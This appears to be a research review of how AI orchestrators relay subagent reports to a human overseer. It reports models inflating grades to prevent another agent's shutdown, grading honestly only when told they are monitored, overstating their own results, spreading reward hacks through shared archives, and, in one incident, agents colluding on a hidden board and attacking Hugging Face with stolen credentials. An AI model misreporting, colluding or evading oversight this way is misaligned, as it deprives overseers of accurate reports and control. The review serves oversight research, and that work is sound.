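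In the customer records example, W1 might report that it compared 500 of its 12,000 records with the originals and that all 500 matched. If B shortens this to "W1's records match the originals", H cannot tell that W1 never checked the other 11,500.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them more likely to draw a broad conclusion, roughly doubling the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. Using a setting that makes a model's output less random cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

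Human experts who summarise medical articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch* did not significantly broaden the articles' conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles. But these experts write for other doctors, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

All ten models are out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The differences between models may matter more. One model broadened five times as many conclusions as another when given the same abstracts and the same plain request, and nobody could have guessed this from a single summary.

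### Drift over many retellings

A report that passes through several layers of agents is summarized several times. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They sent each of 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 steps, where the model at each step saw only the previous step's output. Depending on the chain, the model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. With six models and five repeats, they ran 1,800 chains.

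At each step, they measured how rude, positive, difficult and long the text was. They then fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its starting score:

```
score after 50 steps  =  I  +  s × starting score
```

Differences between the original texts survive if *s* is close to 1, but the texts end up alike if *s* is close to 0. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text towards the same score, *I* / (1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The strength of the pull is 1 − *s*.

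Suppose *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. An alarming report that starts at −0.8 ends at −0.02, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.62. The gap between them shrinks from 1.6 to 0.64, so a reader at the end of the chain would find it much harder to tell which was the warning.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and measure. The attractors were weakest when models were told only to rephrase the text and strongest when they were told to continue it. Rudeness disappeared fastest, which is probably welcome in a chatbot, but if W3 words a warning bluntly, the bluntness may disappear first.

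Results after one step also poorly predicted results after many. When the models wrote something inspired by a text, Mistral-7B's output was at first less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

None of the four metrics measures whether the facts were preserved, and most of the models were small ones that nobody would now choose as an orchestrator. Fifty steps is also far more than the two or three between a worker's subagent and H. The experiment is better evidence for giving an intermediary a narrow instruction than for any particular amount of drift.

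### What summaries leave out

Tests from 2026 check the content of summaries more directly, and they repeatedly show omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omissions to be the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records.

A model can leave things out without getting anything wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers with experts' answers to questions about research on microbes and cancer. In 75 question instances, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro neither invented nor distorted anything, and the models sometimes raised important points that the experts had missed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro made 68 omissions of information that the experts had included. If B performed like this, H could trust every sentence and still not hear about the skipped check.

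AI systems also still invent claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) rated AI summaries of clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the biggest problem, with an average score of 1.55, followed by numerical accuracy at 2.29. One person rated all 51 pairs of texts, so another rater might have ranked the problems differently.

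Organisations often rely on a second model to catch such errors, as the insurer does with its judge. A judge that catches inventions is easier to build than one that catches omissions, because it can take each statement in the summary and look for support in the original. Catching omissions requires going through the original and deciding which of the missing items matter.

Some developers don't ask an AI judge to check for omissions at all. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a judge that its researchers had used in production to compare clinical notes with transcripts. The judge's instructions said that information missing from the note was not an error and must not be flagged. The researchers compared this wording with one that dropped the exclusion and another that told the judge to flag clinically significant omissions. A manager who saw only that a note had "passed"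 would not know which wording the judge had used.

Lin and colleagues trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, so that it learned which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tend to include. The program lists sentences that seem important but that an AI summary does not cover, and it costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. An overseer of AI agents would struggle to copy this method, because there is no comparable archive of agent logs that people summarised by hand.

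*Facts Without Rules* (2026) finds that summaries handed from one agent to another can include information but omit the restrictions on its use. The next agent cannot tell that a restriction applied and treats the information as ordinary. For example, B might give W4 a customer's address without W3's note that only the billing team may use it.

The wording of a handoff can also weaken an order to stop. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), researchers kept a restriction fixed and varied how it reached the next agent. They shortened the handoff, repeated that everyone agreed, put a plan or deadline ahead of the problem, left the approval to someone later in the chain, or mentioned a similar case that had gone ahead. They checked whether the restriction survived and whether the next agent did the forbidden thing. B could write "Switch planned for tonight. W3 notes a timeout on the integrity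 check", which is true but puts the deadline first and turns W3's advice to wait into a remark about a plan already under way.

Sometimes an agent misunderstands the evidence before it writes a summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tests chains of agents that must work out a set of rules and leave notes for the next agent. Because the researchers know the rules, they can check every statement in a note for accuracy and compare a summary of the evidence with a summary of a summary. If B has misunderstood why the check timed out, its report will be wrong however carefully B writes it.

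### Reports on an agent's own work

An orchestrator's report is partly about itself, since it chose the plan and assigned the tasks. The research group Epoch AI has evidence on how current models describe their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had presented in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

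The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their write-ups overstated the results. Owen and Bye's article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had measured the gains itself, but H has only the write-up. If W3 overstates its progress and B then drops W3's remaining qualifications, the two errors add up.

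### Grading a model that faces shutdown

None of these experiments gives the reporting model a reason to mislead anyone. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, comes closest to testing B's position with something at stake. In it, one model graded another when an honest grade would get the other model shut down. The study tested eight models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

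Two of their scenarios concern reporting. In one, a fictional company called OpenBrain asks the model for a report on the year's financial performance. The model finds 12 months of revenue and costs for a product, another AI agent, along with company guidelines for grading it from A to C. The agent has lost money, so under the guidelines it should get a C, which means shutdown.

In the other, the model scores 20 of the agent's answers to mathematics, science and factual questions. Company policy is to shut down any agent that averages below 80 per cent, and this agent's true average is lower. Other versions use lists of associated words, which the model scores for creativity, or harmless stand-ins for harmful content, and set the threshold at 80 or 90.

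Before grading, the model can read a memory file about its history with the agent. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes what the file contains. According to the file, the model and the agent had played 47 rounds of games that reward cooperation, which left the agent with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The games are unrelated to the grading task, and the prompt contains no instruction to protect anyone. The agent also offers the model nothing, whereas in Tirole's model the agent pays the supervisor to hide evidence.

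A model might give a failing agent a passing grade simply because it is a generous or careless grader. Potter and colleagues therefore ran the same task without any mention of shutdown and subtracted the result:

```
inflation  =  share of grades inflated when a low grade means shutdown
              −  share of grades inflated when nobody mentions shutdown
```

If a model passes the failing agent in 30 of 50 runs with the shutdown policy and in 10 of 50 without it, its inflation rate is 40 percentage points. The agent's work is the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the stakes, as expected if the model is deliberately misreporting.

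All eight models protected the other agent in at least some of the scenarios. They did so more for agents with a cooperative history, but also for agents with a poor one. The rates reached 99 per cent, but that is the maximum across everything Potter and colleagues measured, including attempts to disable the shutdown system and to copy the agent's files, and not a rate of false grading.

The models' written reasoning makes arithmetic slips an unlikely explanation. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons to mark wrong answers as correct, so that the agent would clear the threshold.

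Potter and colleagues also varied what they told the models about monitoring. In one prompt, they told the models that the company reviewed the grades and would retrain or replace evaluators that broke the rules. In another, they said that nobody was monitoring. According to Kahn, some models graded accurately when told about the review but altered the scores otherwise. If B behaved the same way, an overseer who announced spot checks would see accurate reports during the checks and learn little about the unchecked ones.

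A separate experiment suggests that models differ in kind as well as in degree. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang put GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 in similar situations. Some overrode the instructions, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully. H could work with a judge that complies and would at least notice one that refuses.

### Repeating the experiment

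In September 2026, another group of researchers repeated the experiments with five of the eight models. Most of the effects were in the same direction as before. Models again biased their evaluations in favour of the other agent, and more so when the two had a good history.

The effect sizes were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran their own unchanged code on Gemini 3 Flash and also got results that differed from their published ones. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, but outsiders cannot check this.

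Chance is another possible reason. The group reports 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history in its description of the method, but 100 in its table of settings. Chance alone can shift the difference between two conditions by up to about 20 points either way with 50 runs in each, or about 14 points with 100. Either number of runs is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

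The group also replaced the AI agent with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. The four models they tested did not protect the AI agent significantly more or less than the employee. This counts against the idea that AI systems favour their own kind. A simpler explanation is that the models avoid giving grades that would hurt the recipient, but the group did not investigate the cause.

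The result is only partly reassuring for H. B may have no special loyalty to W3, but it could still soften any report that would get somebody into trouble, and H needs those reports most.

### Which reports a broker prefers

A broker may also receive reports from people. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between offers of consumer products, academic papers and films, some described by people and others by language models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models all tended to choose the offers with AI-written descriptions. A small group of people who judged the same material favoured the AI descriptions less, which suggests that better writing alone may not explain the models' preference.

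This is consistent with the result about the human employee, because that experiment varied who would suffer from a bad grade, while Laurito and colleagues varied who had written the text.

Suppose an engineer looks at W3's part of the database and writes to B, "340 missing, wouldn't switch yet." W1, W2 and W4 each send three polished paragraphs about their progress. If B has the same preference, it may give the engineer's line less space in the summary than it deserves. This is only a prediction, because choosing an offer is a different task from summarising reports. A developer could test it by giving B the same facts twice and swapping which of them appear in the engineer's words. Until someone runs that test, H should not count a human source as an independent check if the source's messages also go through B.

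### Objections to the shutdown experiments

OpenBrain does not exist, and its policies spell out what will happen to a failing agent, so a model might treat the scene as fiction and act out a familiar story about AI systems that stick together. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know why the models behave this way. Role-playing is one of the explanations the team considers. The follow-up includes versions that name each model's actual developer and replace the trust games with ordinary chat about weather, travel and astronomy. If inflation depended on the fictional company or the games, it should shrink in those versions.

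The follow-up also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that developers use for real work. According to Kahn, Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the other agent's files to safety there too. But the team used these tools only for the file-moving scenarios, so the results do not show that a model would inflate grades when using these tools. The setup was also not fully realistic, since in 16 runs agents examined the supposed model file closely and found that it was almost entirely zeros.

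Another objection is that the prompts encourage initiative. The standard prompt tells the model to keep working until it has nothing left to do and states that it does "not need permission to complete an assigned task". Prompt wording can matter a great deal. Google DeepMind's earlier paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced a well-known case of a model resisting shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish its task, and the resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

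That explanation fits false grading less well. Resisting shutdown can help a model finish its task, but a model that gives a false grade has failed at its task. Song also told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task. The follow-up still tests one version without the passage about permission and another in which the policy states that grades "must reflect the underlying financial data exactly". If a model inflates a grade after reading that sentence, uncertainty about what the company wanted cannot be the reason. Any organisation with a judge model could compare its grades with and without the same sentence.

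The researchers also used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to read the results. In the grading scenarios, it mostly had to find the grade in a report, which takes little judgment. Deciding whether a model had refused the task is harder. The group that repeated the experiments also used GPT-4.1 mini, so both sets of results could contain the same mistakes, although the group checked 50 of the model's readings by hand.

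Refusals also complicate the rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused to complete a task that would shut down the other agent, arguing that the agent deserved an appeal. The formula divides by all runs, including refusals. If a model refuses in 20 of 50 runs and inflates the grade in 15, its rate before subtracting the baseline is 30 per cent, but half of the grades it gave are false, which H would want to know.

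### From staged scenes to products

Scoring choices can matter even more than this. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR also believes that a task's exact wording affects how often models cheat. A rate of false grading likewise applies only to one model, one prompt and one way of counting.

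Staged scenes are good for showing that something can happen. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way, with case studies of models that mislabelled data, sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Scenes are also good for comparisons, because researchers can change one sentence and keep the rest the same, so the effect of the shutdown policy on grades is stronger evidence than any single rate.

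How often a judge model inflates grades in real use also depends on how often an honest grade would get an agent shut down. Suppose a company's judge grades 1,000 agents a year, of which 20 deserve to fail and would be shut down. If the judge inflates half of the failing grades, 10 bad agents stay in service. The judge has graded 99 per cent of the agents correctly, and a test on randomly chosen agents would probably make it look excellent. To find the problem, the company would have to test the judge on agents the company already knows should fail.

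## Experiments that vary how AI agents are connected

The experiments on summaries and grades examined what a single model wrote. Other researchers keep the models and tasks the same and change which agents can communicate, much as Leavitt did with students by blocking slots between them. Most of these researchers measure whether the team completes its task, not whether a person overseeing it is well informed, so their results apply to H only indirectly.

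### A centre that compares answers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results, and the other agents cannot contact each other. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other directly. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents.

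Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with the same tools, the same prompts and matched computing budgets. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair.

| Arrangement | Error growth | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Rate of omitting needed context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
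| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 24.1% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 11.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 8.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | not given |

Error growth is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced while working. A figure of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams had the lowest error growth of any type of team but completed slightly fewer tasks than decentralised ones. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error growth did not significantly predict success.

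Independent and centralised teams look similar on a network map because every worker in both connects only to the centre. The important difference is that the orchestrator in a centralised team checks what it receives, while the aggregator in an independent team does not. The low error growth in centralised teams is therefore evidence that checking limits errors, not a reason to expect the same from an intermediary that only merges reports.

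Centralised teams also omitted needed context least often. That is encouraging, but an omission counted only if the agents needed the missing item for their next step. B could finish copying the customer records without mentioning that W3 had skipped a check, and a benchmark that scored only the copying would record no error.

In an earlier experiment, Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent in a team faulty (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, 2024). They used six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made hard-to-notice errors. In others they intercepted its messages and corrupted about a fifth of the lines.

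Average performance on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical systems, 10.5 per cent in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and 23.7 per cent in linear systems, where each agent hands its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems (12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two methods), so the ranking is more dependable than the exact figures. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the agent at the top, which saw several answers to the same problem and could notice when one was wrong.

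A follow-up study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite. The researchers dropped, delayed or altered nearly 16,000 messages between agents. Teams with a flat layout still succeeded in 53.0 per cent of these runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for a sequential layout and 3.2 per cent for a hierarchical one.

The two papers use the same words for different networks. Huang and colleagues' judge had rival answers to compare, while Zhou and colleagues' supervisor received evidence from only one worker. In Zhou and colleagues' sequential layout, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, which passes it to an agent that makes the decision. Their flat layout keeps this chain and adds a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent.

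That line accounts for most of the difference. When the message carrying the worker's evidence never arrived, success was 66.5 percentage points higher in the flat layout than in the sequential one. When the fault occurred before the two routes split, the gap was less than one percentage point, because both routes then depended on the same damaged information. Switching to the flat layout turned 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs into successes, while switching to a different model did so for less than 5 per cent. The success rates partly reflect strict grading, since a run with the right answer could still fail if the required evidence was missing.

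The extra line helped much less with messages that looked complete. A missing message usually caused a visible failure because the next agent was waiting for it. But when Zhou and colleagues removed part of the evidence and left the message readable, 76.2 per cent of the resulting failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate warning. Across all types of fault, silent failures occurred in 17.6 per cent of runs with the sequential layout and 16.6 per cent with the flat one. B's report could similarly leave out the skipped check, and H could receive it on time with no sign that anything was missing.

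### A fault in the hub

The agents at the top did well in Huang and colleagues' main tests partly because the researchers corrupted a coder, a debater or another agent that did the work, and never the one that produced the final result.

Few experiments make the hub faulty. Huang and colleagues came close to this in a short follow-up on two systems, where they made the agent that gave instructions faulty instead of the one that followed them. On 164 programming problems, one system scored 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty worker, and the other scored 22.0% and 26.8%. These gaps equal about seven and eight problems. Huang and colleagues had classed neither system as hierarchical, so they did not test a faulty top agent in the structure that had coped best with a faulty worker.

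Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in teams of AI agents built with LangGraph and CrewAI, two software frameworks in which a central agent (the hub) manages the others (the workers). An agent counted as having adopted the claim if it repeated or relied on it without rejecting it. When the claim started in the hub, every agent adopted it in both frameworks. When it started in a worker, 9.7 per cent of agents adopted it in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI.

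Suppose the LangGraph rates hold for B and four workers, and all five agents are equally likely to introduce a false claim. For each claim that starts in B and reaches the whole team, the four workers introduce one each, and these reach a combined 38.8 per cent (4 × 9.7). B then causes 72 per cent of the spread, although it is one agent in five. B would have to make false claims about 2.6 times less often than each worker to cause no more spread than the four workers together. For this kind of error at least, the orchestrator would be the wrong agent to run on a cheaper model to save money.

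On one web-research benchmark, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator outperformed teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. But they measured task success, and a weak orchestrator may well combine good answers adequately yet judge poorly which doubts to pass on.

A hub also contains errors only if it rejects them, and whether it does can depend on how they are worded. In other tests, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into the same two frameworks, as an attacker would. When they stated the claim plainly, it corrupted the final result in at most 12 per cent of runs. When they presented it as company policy or as already approved by an administrator, it did so in 32 to 52 per cent of CrewAI runs and in all LangGraph runs. If B tells the workers that H has approved deleting the old records, they are likely to treat the claim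 in much the same way.

Neither experiment had a hub that knew the truth and told a person something else. Xie and colleagues' hub was more like a B that sincerely believes the integrity check has passed. Their results show how far such a belief spreads among agents, but they did not measure H's belief.

### A coordinator the workers cannot see

Workers might treat B's messages with care if they know B wrote them. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested what happens when they don't know, in 365 runs of five agents each. Some groups had a visible leader that summarised the discussion under its own name. Others had a hidden coordinator that edited and redistributed messages, which the workers saw as automatic notices that "Team policy has been updated". The rest had no coordinator. Half of the groups also received long ethical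 instructions.

In 180 of the runs, the agents were residents of a shared building whose management system put growing pressure on them, first to disclose private information and eventually to expel somebody into the cold. Each agent could speak publicly, whisper to another agent or write a private monologue. Fukui combined three measures of what they wrote into a "dissociation index":

```
index  =  z(private share of actions)  +  z(protective words)  −  z(sexual words)
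```

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all runs. Among groups with ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 with a hidden coordinator, −0.34 with a visible leader and −0.08 with neither.

The index counts only keywords and private messages, although its name suggests a mental state. Keyword counts were similar with hidden and visible coordinators, so most of the difference came from the private share. Hidden coordinators took 43.7 per cent of their actions in private, compared with 21.5 per cent for visible leaders. This is unsurprising, since hidden coordinators were told that nobody knew they existed. The workers' private share also rose from 5.4 to 11.2 per cent when the coordinator was hidden, which is harder to dismiss. But these workers also received anonymous policy notices instead of signed summaries, so hiding the coordinator was not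 the only change.

Keyword searches can also mislead. Fukui searched the workers' messages for keywords suggesting that they had detected the hidden coordinator and found 16 matches, all false alarms. One was the word "censored" in a discussion of the Tiananmen protests.

In the other 185 runs, the groups reviewed a software specification. In 125 of these, it contained three planted errors: a contradiction about how fast the system should process data, a security hole, and employee monitoring with a deeply buried opt-out. Detection was at least 98 per cent for every error, so one arrangement could hardly do better than another. The keyword scoring was also lenient, since Fukui's keywords appeared in all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted errors. Keyword counts distinguished the two versions fairly well for the contradiction and the security hole, but words about monitoring were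 common in reviews of both.

Fukui concludes that hiding the coordinator distorts internal states in a way that behavioral tests miss. The results fit a less alarming reading equally well, that the agents used the private channel more but with no practical effect. Harder review tasks could help decide between these readings.

All the main runs used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other models may respond quite differently: in small pilots of the code review with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of runs that caught any planted error fell from 89 to 11 per cent over three rounds. Fukui registered the study plan only on 15 March 2026, one day after completing the discussion runs and while the code reviews were under way. Fukui reports that the analysis began after registration, which would limit the scope for fitting hypotheses to results. The plan did not include the comparisons between coordinators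 and their workers.

The hidden coordinator edited other agents' messages, but none of Fukui's measures compares the originals with the edited versions. A researcher with the logs could make that comparison, which would be the most useful measurement for H because it would show directly whether a coordinator distorts messages more when nobody knows it is there.

### Believing a worker because of its label

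An orchestrator often receives conflicting accounts and has to choose between them. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied how this choice depends on labels naming the model behind each worker. They built 1,890 tasks, each with four workers. One worker had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction, and the other three served the user. In some tasks the labels were false.

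In one run, a user asked for help freeing disk space with a cleaning tool that was actually set to delete every cache directory. An outside worker was falsely labeled as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator let this worker run the tool, while the worker that really belonged to the family only inspected the script. Another worker checked the result after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

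When another worker had contradicted the risky worker, the orchestrator still acted on the risky worker's response in an average of 72.0 per cent of cases across 16 combinations of orchestrator and software, with a range of 48 to 100 per cent. This happened in 760 of the 27,826 valid runs, or just under 3 per cent. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. When the orchestrator had to consult all four workers, a safer response was available in 84.0 per cent of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0 per cent.

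A language model judged these runs. It agreed with human experts reasonably well on a sample of 96, but not closely enough for small differences between systems to be meaningful.

Mao and colleagues measured orchestrators' actions rather than their reports, but B has to make the same choice when it writes a summary. If W1 reports that the integrity check passed and W3 reports that it never finished, B may write that it passed because W1 has a more familiar label. H would then not learn that the workers disagreed. This could happen even if B were not trying to protect W1, unlike the case of the models that inflated a failing agent's grade to prevent its shutdown.

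Of three defences, hiding the labels from the orchestrator helped most consistently. Telling it to verify before acting helped only when the surrounding software returned enough evidence. That software also determined which workers' responses reached the orchestrator, so a report can lose information before the broker reads it.

### What spreads between workers

If W1 could talk to W3, they could compare what B had told them, but the same link could spread W3's habit of skipping checks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this kind of spread with programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could stay honest by submitting correct code and accepting the failed test, or by pointing out that the test was wrong. They cheated if they broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

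When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether it had been accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. The record was still empty in that round, so agents could not have learned to cheat from their teammates. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Someone who had compared the teams only with single agents working without that sentence might have wrongly concluded that connecting the agents caused the increase.

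From the second round on, the record held real entries. Any agent that opened it could see which of its teammates' code had been accepted and copy that code, including code that cheated.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how cheating spread through a shared archive among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true, and the checker accepted the result. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the archive, where other agents looking for techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

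Xie and colleagues' model of how claims spread helps to explain why extra links have a cost. Let *β* be the chance that an agent adopts a claim from a neighbour in one round, and *δ* the chance that it later drops the claim. Let *ρ* be a measure of how densely the agents are connected (the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who receives messages from whom). A claim that starts small will grow if

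```
β × ρ  >  δ
```

For B and four workers, *ρ* is 2 if every message goes through B and 4 if everyone can talk to everyone. With the same *β*, the extra links would double the left-hand side. But in the experiments, *β* was 0.67 in centralised teams and only 0.37 in decentralised ones. For a team of five, this makes the left-hand side similar in the two cases, at 1.34 and 1.48, and *δ* was close to zero in both. The false claim eventually reached 100 per cent of agents in the centralised teams and 98 per cent in the decentralised ones. Links between workers do not reliably correct a shared error, even though Leavitt's students in the circle often corrected their own errors.

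Whether more contact helps also depends on what the agents are inclined to do. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents play six games for 20 rounds each. The agents could not send messages, but each open link let one agent see another's past moves. The researchers varied how many of the 90 possible links were open.

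In three of the games, the choice that attracted an individual agent was also broadly good for the group, and more links between agents improved the total result or made little difference. In the other three, individual and group interests conflicted, and more links tended to make the result worse. In one of these, each agent could contribute to a common fund or keep its money and still benefit from the others' contributions. The group did best when no agent could see the others' moves, because seeing others hold back encouraged agents to do the same.

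The same reasoning applies to the four workers copying records. If B rewards each of them for finishing early, W1 may start skipping the integrity check when it sees W3 get ahead by doing so. If the reward instead depends on all 48,000 records being correct, W1 might share a fix when it sees W3 time out.

Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of links at 40 and varied their pattern. The pattern hardly mattered when individual and group interests agreed. When they conflicted, the worst arrangement was a "barbell", two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, because a harmful habit could become entrenched within a cluster. Whoever occupies the bridge has the kind of position Burt described, so an organisation that splits its workers into two isolated teams could both strengthen the broker between them and make the teams behave worse.

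The evidence for these patterns is limited. All ten agents ran on the same small model, and there was no overseer. With only three games of each kind, even a perfect split between the two kinds would occur by chance one time in 20.

Opening more links does not guarantee that messages will be spread evenly. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked four older language models to choose connections for new members joining social networks that grew to 1,500 members. The models consistently favoured members who already had many connections. If worker agents have the same preference when they choose whom to consult, an unplanned hub could form even when a developer lets them all talk freely.

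## Observations of AI intermediaries in use

An unplanned hub formed among AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Garicano's argument about collusion concerns the same incident.)

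Three outsiders then tried to establish what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had to do most of their reading through other AI agents, so their report also documents how overseers came to depend on an AI intermediary.

### Investigating agents through other agents

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They had six days on site over three visits. Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 700,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

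The investigators gave the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often managed several layers of subagents, picked out a small number of excerpts for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but a single message from the board made little sense without a lot of context.

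Unlike H, who is cut off from the evidence, the investigators could open any transcript they had. But they did not have time to read most of the transcripts, so they had to take much of the analysis on trust.

Wijk and colleagues expect that their analysis contains errors they did not catch. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An AI search for one kind of misconduct flagged 96 transcripts but missed several other cases that the investigators found. By a narrow definition, at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown an interest in such misconduct, while looser and broader definitions gave about 50 per cent.

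The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another analysis agent, running the same model, review the episode. It added to the bias by answering that the first agent might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

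Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception. They worried that the bias made the agents under investigation look more honest than they were, but also more impressive and better coordinated. A reader therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that everything was worse than described.

The investigators also had no protection against analysis agents that set out to deceive them. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack, and an unreleased research model accounted for nearly all the rest. The investigators thought that reading about agents colluding might encourage the analysis agents to collude too. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have spotted any. In the customer records example, H would be in a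 similar position after asking a copy of W3 to investigate W3.

Wijk and colleagues reply that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, and the estimate of 30 years' reading supports them. This is a good reason to use the analysis agents, but it does not make the results more reliable. The investigators think a human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They are also less confident in their conclusions than they would be about an incident simple enough to investigate by hand.

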